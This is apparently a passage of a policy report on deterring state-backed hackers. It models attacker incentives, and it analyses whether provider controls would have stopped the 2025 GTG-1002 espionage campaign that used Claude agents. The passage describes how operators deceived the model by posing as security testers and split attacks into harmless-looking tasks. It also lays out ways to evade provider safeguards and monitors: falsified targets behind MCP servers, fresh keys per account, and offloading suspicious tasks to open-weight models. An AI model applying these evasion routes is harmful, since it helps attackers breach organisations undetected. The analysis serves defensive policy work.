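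In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe that the harm an action brings them will outweigh the benefit they can expect. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterward, so the defender has to know who attacked. Deterrence by denial makes the attack less likely to succeed or more work to carry out, and Nye calls it "indifferent to attribution". For example, a scanner service that requires the owner's signature rejects an intruder whether or not anyone knows who the intruder is.

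### A model of the decision

Suppose an attacker goes ahead when

p·B > c + q·s

Here p is the chance of success, B the gain, c the cost of operating, q the chance that investigators identify the attacker, and s the average penalty after identification, including cases that never lead to an arrest.

In this example with invented figures, two attackers would each pay $1 million to avoid prison. The first is a criminal in a country with effective police, where identification leads to prison half the time, so s is $500,000. The second works for a state and seldom travels abroad, so identification leads to prison only once in 200 times and s is $5,000. Each spends $5,000 on an attack that has a 10% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 2% chance of getting the attacker identified.

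| Situation | Expected gain | Criminal's expected cost | State employee's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | $15,000, attacks | $5,100, attacks |
| Chance of identification rises to 10% | $20,000 | $55,000, stops | $5,500, attacks |
| Identification becomes certain | $20,000 | $505,000, stops | $10,000, attacks |
| Operating cost rises to $25,000 | $20,000 | $35,000, stops | $25,100, stops |
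| Chance of success falls to 2% | $4,000 | $15,000, stops | $5,100, stops |

The criminal gives up once the chance of being identified exceeds 3%, but the state employee attacks even when identification is certain, because being identified adds at most $5,000 to the cost of an attack. Better defences stop both attackers.

Denial may also fail against an attacker who values the same files more highly. If an intelligence agency valued them at $2 million, even a 2% chance of success would give it an expected gain of $40,000, more than the state employee's cost in any row of the table. Nye similarly judges that good defences can stop most unsophisticated attackers, but that some attacks by a major power's military or intelligence agencies will get through most defences. Defenders can still reduce how often such an agency succeeds, even if they can't deter it from trying.

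AI agents also lower c. Anthropic points out that defenders used to set spies back by detecting their tools, which the spies then had to replace. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt detected malware automatically, so each detection set the group back much less. Nye writes that a victim can also hurt an unidentified attacker by publishing the attack code, so that others can fix the flaws it uses. This hurts the attacker less if agents can quickly find new flaws.

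### Is the penalty really near zero?

Some people accused of hacking for states have ended up in American courts. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan, according to The Record, and Italy extradited him in April 2026. The US Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that he was a contractor who stole COVID-19 research and broke into email servers under the direction of China's Ministry of State Security. Each of the most serious charges carries up to 20 years in prison. Xu says the police have the wrong man. In the same announcement, an FBI official warned that other contractors "face the same risk".

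In June 2026, Montenegro arrested an Iranian-Turkish national at the request of the United States (Connor, 2026, *Montenegro arrests Iran-linked hacker wanted by US*). *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US* (Arghire, 2026) identifies the man Montenegro extradited to the US as Amir Barati, an alleged member of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian organisation that US prosecutors accuse of hacking universities.

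Punishment can also come years after an attack. Ahmad Umar Agha, a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. The Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* announced charges in 2016, when officials believed he was in Syria. *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US After Over a Decade on the Run* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a US court has sentenced him to 42 months. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, a penalty ten years away counts for 39% as much as the same penalty today.

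*Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a study of American charges against state-backed hackers, describes earlier arrests. Canada arrested Su Bin, an employee of a small aerospace firm who told Chinese military hackers which files to steal, and Karim Baratov, a criminal who helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo. Neither was an intelligence officer. But in 2018 Belgium extradited Yanjun Xu, a senior officer in China's Ministry of State Security, on charges of stealing aviation secrets, so officers who travel are also at risk.

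These cases show that s is above zero, though it is probably still low for someone who stays in their home country. In the model, if investigators identify one attacker in ten, the state employee gives up only when the chance of prison after identification exceeds 15%, which is 30 times the chance assumed above.

Prosecutors also have to decide whether to announce charges before an arrest. Doing so may deter others and restrict the suspect's travel, but it makes an arrest less likely. The Justice Department unsealed Xu Zewei's indictment only after his arrest, and Barati did not appear on the FBI's public list of nine Iranians charged in 2018 over the Mabna campaign, according to Iran International. If the US had publicly named either man first, he might have avoided the country that arrested him. Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was publicly charged in 2025 and is still at large. In October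 the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*).

### What happened after charges and sanctions

Maurer and Hinck (2019) describe two camps in the debate over whether charging foreign hackers deters them, and China's behaviour offers some support to both. In May 2014, the US charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage, and Canada arrested Su Bin the next month. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack companies to benefit their own firms, and security companies then reported a significant drop in Chinese thefts from American businesses. *Persistent Enforcement* credits the 2014 charges with helping to bring about the agreement.

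The drop did not last. By early 2018, researchers were reporting more Chinese hacking for trade secrets, and some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argue that the charges failed to deter the thefts. *Attribution by Indictment* says that the cause of the earlier decline is unclear and that claims of success appear to have been premature. China also halted its participation in a joint working group on cyber issues in response to the charges.

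The threat of economic measures, rather than the charges, may have influenced China. Participants at a September 2025 meeting run by RUSI, a British defence think tank, said that sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had limited direct effect, but that the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on the 2015 negotiations. Nye calls the restraint that comes from having trade and other ties to lose "entanglement". Such ties give the US some influence over China but much less over North Korea. The 2015 agreement is therefore weak evidence that naming an officer deters that officer.

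The evidence for deterrence is weaker for Russia. CrowdStrike's 2019 threat report found no sign that state hacking groups named in indictments had become less active, according to TechTarget. RUSI's participants noted that some Russian intelligence operatives were praised at home after the US sanctioned them. For them, s may even be negative, in which case a higher chance of identification would make an attack slightly more attractive.

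Governments can also take away an attacker's infrastructure. In October 2024, Microsoft and the Justice Department seized 107 domains that a group linked to the FSB, a Russian security service, used for phishing. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) finds that such operations disrupt particular campaigns, but that the groups quickly move to new hosts, register new domains and find other ways to pay, so their operating costs rise only temporarily.

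Sanctions affect some attackers more than others. The EU had used its dedicated cyber regime against only 17 people and four entities by the time of RUSI's meeting, and participants had seen little evidence that it had frozen significant assets. Intelligence officers rarely keep money in the West anyway. Iranian hackers have felt more pressure because sanctions can cut off their access to Western technology and finance. North Korean hackers still steal cryptocurrency, but sanctions and seizures have made it much harder for them to turn it into usable money. That lowers B in the model, and would do so even if nobody could name the individual thief.

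Charging hackers has drawbacks. According to *Persistent Enforcement*, the evidence in an indictment can reveal how American intelligence works, and the charges can take years to prepare. One indictment unsealed in 2018 covered hacking from 2011 to 2015. Other governments may also retaliate, as Russia did when it blacklisted Justice Department officials over the detention of the Russian hacker Roman Seleznev in the Maldives. But a government that charges nobody may seem to tolerate the attacks.

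The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that defence and resilience alone have proved inadequate and that greater accountability would help to deter attacks. Nye made a related point in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*: punishment and defence together can influence even a major intelligence agency's calculations. In the model, this holds when the attacker is close to breaking even. The attack remains profitable if defenders only raise the state employee's operating cost to $16,000 or only make identification certain. If they do both, the expected cost is $21,000, most of it from the defences, and the employee stops.

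### Where stricter identity checks send intruders

The argument so far assumes that attackers cannot avoid the higher chance of identification, but an intruder who uses a stolen account can avoid much of it, and suspicion falls on the account's owner. If the owner is Ana, the police where she lives can easily question her, and her employer can suspend her while it investigates. The rule then puts an innocent person at risk without deterring the intruder. Early suspicion can be wrong even in a major case. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, but Nye notes that the Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

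An intruder can also avoid AI providers by running a published, or "open-weight", model. Suppose providers introduce checks that raise the criminal's chance of identification to 10%. If the criminal runs an open-weight model on a rented server instead, the chance stays at 2% but the operating cost rises by $3,400, about the price of a week on eight data-centre chips at typical 2025 rates. The expected cost is now $18,400, so the attack is worthwhile again if the open-weight model is as good as the provider's. If the model is weaker and cuts the chance of success from 10% to below 9.2%, the criminal stops. The state employee would stop only if the chance of success fell below about 4%.

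The effect of identity checks on the criminal therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail commercial ones. In September 2025, a NIST centre that tests AI models compared American models with open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models were roughly four to eight months behind in general ability.

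Newer models have since replaced those that NIST tested, so the 20% gap is out of date. The time downloadable models take to match commercial ones is more informative. If it is still under a year, an intruder in December 2026 can download a model about as capable as the commercial ones that ran attacks in 2025. Identity checks would then keep the newest hacking skills from anonymous users only for some months, which would give defenders time to find and fix flaws first.

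There is evidence that intruders use open-weight models, but less evidence of how often. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for the infected computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military intelligence group APT28. LameHug reached the model through an online service run by Hugging Face, so the company could still have cut off its access. A count based on known cases would miss many attacks that use privately run models.

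### Who still has something to lose

Contractors hired by a state are often the easiest attackers to deter. An agency may not care if the US names a contractor, but the contractor may want to travel abroad, move money overseas or sell the business one day. Chatham House calls the effect of such personal risks "micro-level" deterrence. If these risks make contractors demand more pay or turn down work, the agency's operating costs rise. The agency can use its own officers instead, but it then loses some of the deniability that contractors provide.

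Being identified can harm a company's dealings with customers and suppliers. In November 2017, the US unsealed charges against three employees of the Chinese company Boyusec for stealing trade secrets, and the company disbanded within about a month. Its staff could have continued the same work elsewhere, so former US officials at RUSI's meeting favoured naming individuals as well as organisations. A firm with foreign business can lose more than its name, because banks and suppliers abroad may refuse to deal with it if it is under sanctions.

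The two students in Hunan might want to study or work abroad, and an American charge could make that dangerous for decades. But a security company at home might see the charge as proof of skill. A warning before a student's first serious intrusion would probably be a stronger deterrent than an indictment years later, when the student already works in the trade.

Resellers of AI access can't hide completely, because they have to advertise and collect payment. RUSI's participants thought that exchanges, technology suppliers and other commercial intermediaries were more vulnerable to sanctions than intelligence officers were. They also pointed to LockBit, a ransomware group that lost credibility with its criminal partners after governments exposed and disrupted it. A reseller depends on the same kind of trust. Shutting one down also makes access harder to get for everyone who bought it there,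 including buyers whom no court can reach.

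## Would these controls have stopped the 2025 AI-run espionage campaign?

In 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, so its operators probably had little reason to fear prosecution abroad. A control could therefore have helped only by blocking their work, exposing it sooner or leaving better evidence.

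### How the campaign worked

The main public account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

For each attack, a person entered the target into a framework the group had built. The framework used Claude to divide the attack into tasks for Claude subagents, such as scanning for flaws, testing passwords and extracting data. It also tracked the attack's progress and combined results from different sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators falsely claimed to be employees of real cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests.

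According to Guru and colleagues, the agents ran in Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and reached their tools through MCP servers. Most of the tools were open-source programs such as network scanners and password crackers.

| Stage | What the agents did | What a person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanned several targets in parallel and listed their services and possible flaws | Whom to attack, and when to move on to exploitation |
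| Exploitation | Wrote and tested attack code, then used it to enter the network | Whether to use the attack |
| Credential use | Collected passwords and certificates and tested which internal systems each one opened | Whether to use the stolen credentials, especially on sensitive systems |
| Data theft | Copied databases, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the data by intelligence value | Which data to take and keep |

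Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their work. In another, the agents took two to six hours to extract a database, and the person took five to 20 minutes. The agents' work made up roughly 86% or more of the total time in both examples. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

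Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the attackers had used "a sophisticated network of many accounts" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Separate copies of Claude worked on parts of the attacks, and the group hid its location behind a network it controlled. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, when an automated system raised an alarm. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

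### Doubts about the account

Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic published no technical indicators for other defenders to look for. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately with partners. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that Anthropic did not name any of the attackers' tools. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company's September 2026 report does include indicators, but that report covers later campaigns.

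Others questioned the automation figure, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). The estimate covers running the attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked how often people had intervened and which tasks ordinary software could have done equally well. Anthropic has not published enough to answer either question.

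Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. His accusation is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that the intrusions didn't happen.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose provider was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted publicity. Graham attributed the choice to American models being the best available. Later evidence makes the choice seem less strange. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with logs and stolen code from another campaign. Its Chinese operators had used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan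 and Taiwan. This is independent evidence that such groups use Claude, though it doesn't confirm what Anthropic reported about GTG-1002.

AI models can now do this kind of work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover, in three of ten attempts. The test networks had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to take over.

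The most important missing fact for judging these controls is how the group obtained its accounts. Anthropic has not said how many accounts there were, what names and payment details were on them, or whether the attackers opened, bought or stole them. It also has not described the victims' defences.

### Who would have written the provenance

The attackers ran the orchestrator, so they would have written any provenance it attached to a task. If a subagent had checked who requested a scan of a bank, they could have used the orchestrator to claim that a security firm was testing the bank at the bank's request. In the actual campaign, they told Claude much the same story without any signature.

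Only people or systems outside the framework could have contradicted that answer. Anthropic had its own records of the accounts, the targets knew they had not ordered a test, and the victims' services could accept or reject a stolen password. Nobody has repeated the campaign with the five controls in place, so the effect each would have had can only be inferred from the published facts.

### A signed chain inside the attackers' framework

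If the framework had given every subagent a signed token with a narrow scope and the purpose "authorised security test", the token would have been valid during reconnaissance, but no system would have required it. The scanning tools ran on the attackers' own machine, and a company's public servers respond to requests that carry no token.

These controls would not have changed the exploitation stage. In Anthropic's example, the agents found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. These requests seem to come from a trusted machine when they reach the systems behind the server. The server is another confused deputy, and the attacker doesn't need a token to exploit it.

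When the agents used stolen credentials and when they copied the data, the victim's database checked the password but not the history of the agent presenting it. A signed delegation chain would therefore not have blocked or delayed the agents at any of the four stages.

These controls might even have helped the attackers. Narrowly scoped tokens could have stopped an agent from attacking the wrong organisation after it made up a finding. The operators already approved the riskiest steps, and signed approvals would have made it harder for an agent to take those steps without approval.

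A signed delegation chain would have added little evidence after the attack. If the framework had used many accounts but signed the tokens it sent to Anthropic with one key, the company could have linked those accounts. The attackers could have avoided this by creating a new key for each account, which takes almost no effort. Investigators who seized the framework might have found a signed history of the campaign, but the agents already kept detailed files on the services they found, the credentials they took and the data they extracted.

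The result would change if Anthropic accepted only chains that start with a security firm it recognises. The attackers would then have needed a real firm's key or a convincing company of their own. But the protection would come from Anthropic's check on the firm, not from the signatures inside the framework.

### A verified customer identity

An identity check would have tested the claim to work for a security firm. Its effect at the start of the campaign depends on the unpublished history of the accounts:

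- If the attackers had opened the accounts with invented details, a check on every account would have refused them, and the group would have had to find real people or companies to front for it.
- If they had stolen the accounts or bought access from a reseller, the owners might already have passed the check, and reconnaissance could have started on the same day.
- If they had registered a front company, the check might have accepted it and recorded a real but misleading name.

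Graham described the group as well resourced and willing to go to great lengths to avoid Anthropic's safeguards. A state sponsor could probably have supplied people with passports, so verification would more likely have delayed the campaign than stopped it. The delay would have been longer if each person could verify only one account, because the campaign used many.

A check on ordinary accounts would have had no further effect on reconnaissance once the group had an account that passed. A provider can require additional checks at the exploitation stage. Since the campaign, Anthropic has started sending some higher-risk security work through its verification programme and blocking prohibited activity, such as mass data theft, in real time on its most capable models. If these rules had applied in September 2025, Claude could have refused to write attack code for an unapproved account, provided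 that the safeguards recognised the request. Whether they would have is uncertain, because the attackers designed each task to look harmless.

A request to test a password against a database looks much like system administration, so Claude would have been less likely to refuse it. Copying a whole database and looking for highly privileged accounts are more suspicious, and a real-time block might have stopped Claude from helping. The victims' systems had no access to the identity check, so it would not have led them to refuse any requests.

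The attackers could have written the attack code themselves, or asked another model for it, and returned to Claude for the other steps. That would have slowed the campaign. Anthropic estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator, and each step a person took over would have reduced the labor saved.

For later proof, the account records would have given investigators a person or company to question, though not necessarily the right one.

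### Linked records across accounts

Anthropic did not need an identifier shared by all the accounts to find the campaign. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This happened up to two weeks after the first confirmed offensive activity, and the investigation then took another ten days to map the campaign. A reliable link between the accounts would mainly have shortened those ten days, because finding one account would have led to the rest.

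Linking the records might also have raised the first alarm sooner. During reconnaissance, scans of a single bank could have been part of a legitimate security test. Linked records would have shown simultaneous scans of technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. That combination would have given Anthropic good reason to ask for proof, although a large security firm could have such a list of clients.

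The evidence would have grown stronger at each later stage. Attack code for one of those targets could still be part of a defensive test. Using stolen passwords systematically across internal systems is less common in such tests, and sorting a company's private data by intelligence value is hard to explain as part of one. A monitor that linked the accounts would probably have flagged the campaign by then, but the attackers might already have taken the data.

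*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this idea because GTG-1002 is one of the 24 campaigns its data is based on. The researchers built the dataset to defeat a safety filter that judged one prompt at a time, and that filter did little better than chance on it. Detectors that examined a user's activity across sessions recovered most of the pattern. But the researchers assumed that each session could be linked to a known user, whereas GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts. The harmless data consisted of invented tasks such as system administration and course preparation, so the result doesn't show whether a detector could distinguish the campaign from a large authorised test.

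The faster an attack is, the less detection can prevent. If the exploitation and database examples had happened one after the other on the same target, the agents would have needed three to ten hours and the person less than 31 minutes. An alarm after one day could have been too late for the first victim, but it could have protected organisations that the group had not yet entered. There may have been few of those, because the group attacked several targets at once.

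The attackers could have used a different set of accounts for each target. Each set would then have looked like one ordinary security test unless Anthropic could link the sets by shared tools, wording or network addresses.

Anthropic's linked records could have shown afterward which accounts worked on which victims. They would have identified the group as a single operator but not as an arm of the Chinese state. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state using other evidence, including the network that hid the attackers, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and a national holiday off.

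### Consent signed by the target

A rule that required the target's signature would have had the best chance of preventing the campaign, because none of the targeted organisations had any reason to approve an espionage operation. But it would have been difficult to find someone to enforce the rule. The attackers ran open-source scanners on their own machine, so no outside scanner service could refuse them. Anthropic would have had to stop Claude from using a tool against any system whose owner had not signed.

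Under such a rule, Claude could still have looked up public information about a target during reconnaissance, but it would have refused to scan the target's servers. At the exploitation stage, it would have refused to test the attack code. Both conclusions assume that Anthropic could recognise an active test and identify the system being tested.

The attackers could have violated that assumption because their own MCP servers stood between Claude and the scanning tools. They could have configured a server to show Claude a practice machine called "lab-1" as the target while sending the traffic to a bank. Anthropic would have seen only the false name unless it controlled the tool or could check the real destination. The attackers could also have asked Claude for code and run it themselves, but they would have lost part of the automation that made the campaign fast.

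Enforcement is harder inside a victim's network, where a provider often can't check who owns a machine. Claude could have refused to use a stolen password without the organisation's signed consent. But by that stage the agents were extracting certificates from the victims' systems. If a victim had kept its consent-signing key on one of those systems, the attackers could have forged its approval. The security team would have prevented this by keeping the key offline.

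When the agents reached the data, the rule could have stopped Claude from connecting to the database and copying it, but not from sorting files the attackers had already downloaded, because sorting them involves no target system.

Even where the rule failed, a provider that asked for consent would have had the forged signature or false destination on record as evidence. The alleged signatory could have confirmed within a day that no test was taking place. This would have helped most if the provider had contacted the target directly when the request arrived.

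### Checks at the victims' own services

The victims' services did not rely on the attackers' stated purpose. Credential checks have little effect during reconnaissance and the first exploit, because the attacker has not yet presented a stolen credential. Stopping those stages would require fixing the flaw or blocking the traffic.

Once the agents had credentials, they tested each one against internal programs, databases, container registries and logging systems to find out what it gave access to. If each credential had worked at only one service, most of these attempts would have failed, and the failures could have alerted the victim. Proof of possession would have been less certain to help, because the agents took authentication certificates from configuration files, where many systems also store the certificates' private keys.

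A delegation chain could have been useful at this point because the victim, not the attacker, would have issued it. If a database had accepted only tokens that came from the company's own login server and identified both an employee and an approved program, a password copied from a configuration file would not have opened it. The attackers could still have taken over an approved program and requested a valid token through it, and the database's log would then have shown an innocent employee's name.

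At the data-theft stage, the service could have limited downloads per credential or required a second person to approve large exports. It could also have required approval for new accounts. In Anthropic's example, the agents created a hidden account before they downloaded the results, and that account would have kept working if the victim had revoked only the stolen credential. Anthropic found signs that the group passed such lasting access to other teams.

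Two cases from 2026 show how little time a victim may have. CyberScoop reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 companies in 34 hours, or about one a minute. Martin reports that one operator went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. At that speed, services have to refuse suspicious requests automatically.

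Monitoring alone is less reliable. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents imitated known hacking groups in 20 experiments on test networks. Detection took between eight minutes and more than two hours, and in three experiments the attacker was never detected. In eight of ten experiments on a simulated company network, the agents used credentials already set up on the system to take over Velociraptor, a tool for managing and investigating computers. Network traffic monitoring could not detect the commands they sent through Velociraptor. An alarm after eight minutes could have interrupted a database theft that took two to six hours, but one after more than two hours might have come too late.

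### Results by stage

Each entry assumes that the party responsible for the control applied it properly and that the attackers had not yet adapted.

| Control | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Credential use | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chain in the attackers' framework | Recorded at most | Recorded at most | Recorded at most | Recorded at most |
| Verified customer identity | Delayed if the attackers had opened the accounts themselves | Attack code refused if Claude recognised the request | Mostly recorded | Some help from Claude refused |
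| Linked records across accounts | Recorded, and perhaps flagged because of the range of targets | Flagged sooner | Flagged sooner | Flagged, but perhaps after the first thefts |
| Consent signed by the target | Active scans refused, public research allowed | Refused | Refused if the provider could identify the target | Copying refused, sorting of downloaded files allowed |
| Checks at the victims' services | No effect | Little effect | Many copied credentials refused | Large exports refused or delayed |

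The controls also differ in whether they mainly prevent an attack, reveal it earlier or help prove who did it. The last column gives the main published fact behind each judgment, and the other entries are inferences.

| Control | Prevention | Earlier detection | Later proof | Published fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chain in the attackers' framework | None | Almost none | Weak, since the attackers write the records | The attackers built and ran the framework |
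| Verified customer identity | Some delay | A little, if false details cause an alarm | A name, possibly the wrong one | The operators falsely claimed to work for security firms |
| Linked records across accounts | Protects some later targets | Strong | Good for linking accounts, weak for naming a sponsor | The group used many accounts, and mapping them took ten days |
| Consent signed by the target | Strong if the provider can see the real target | Good if the provider contacts the target | Evidence of a forged or missing approval | People chose the targets, and Claude scanned them |
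| Checks at the victims' services | Strong against copied credentials, weak against a hijacked machine | Good if failed attempts cause an alarm | A record of what the attackers reached | The agents tested stolen credentials across many internal systems |

Requiring consent would have worked well alongside the victims' own checks, because it could have blocked the early scans and the checks could have limited the damage from any attack that got through. Linked records would have been the best way to find the other targets once one part of the campaign was discovered.

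### If the attackers had changed models

Three of these controls depend on a provider: customer identity, linked accounts and, in this case, the target's consent. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect the campaign only because the attackers had to use an American company's system. Attackers now have better alternatives. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 perform about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. A group that runs such a model on its own servers avoids all three controls.

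The attackers could also have divided the work between models. The operators Hunt.io discovered used both Claude Code and DeepSeek to rework attack code and create phishing pages. GTG-1002 could have sent the most suspicious tasks to its own model and the ordinary programming to Claude. Anthropic would then have had weaker evidence, even with perfect links between the accounts.

The checks at the victims' services would have treated a stolen credential the same way whether Claude or DeepSeek presented it.
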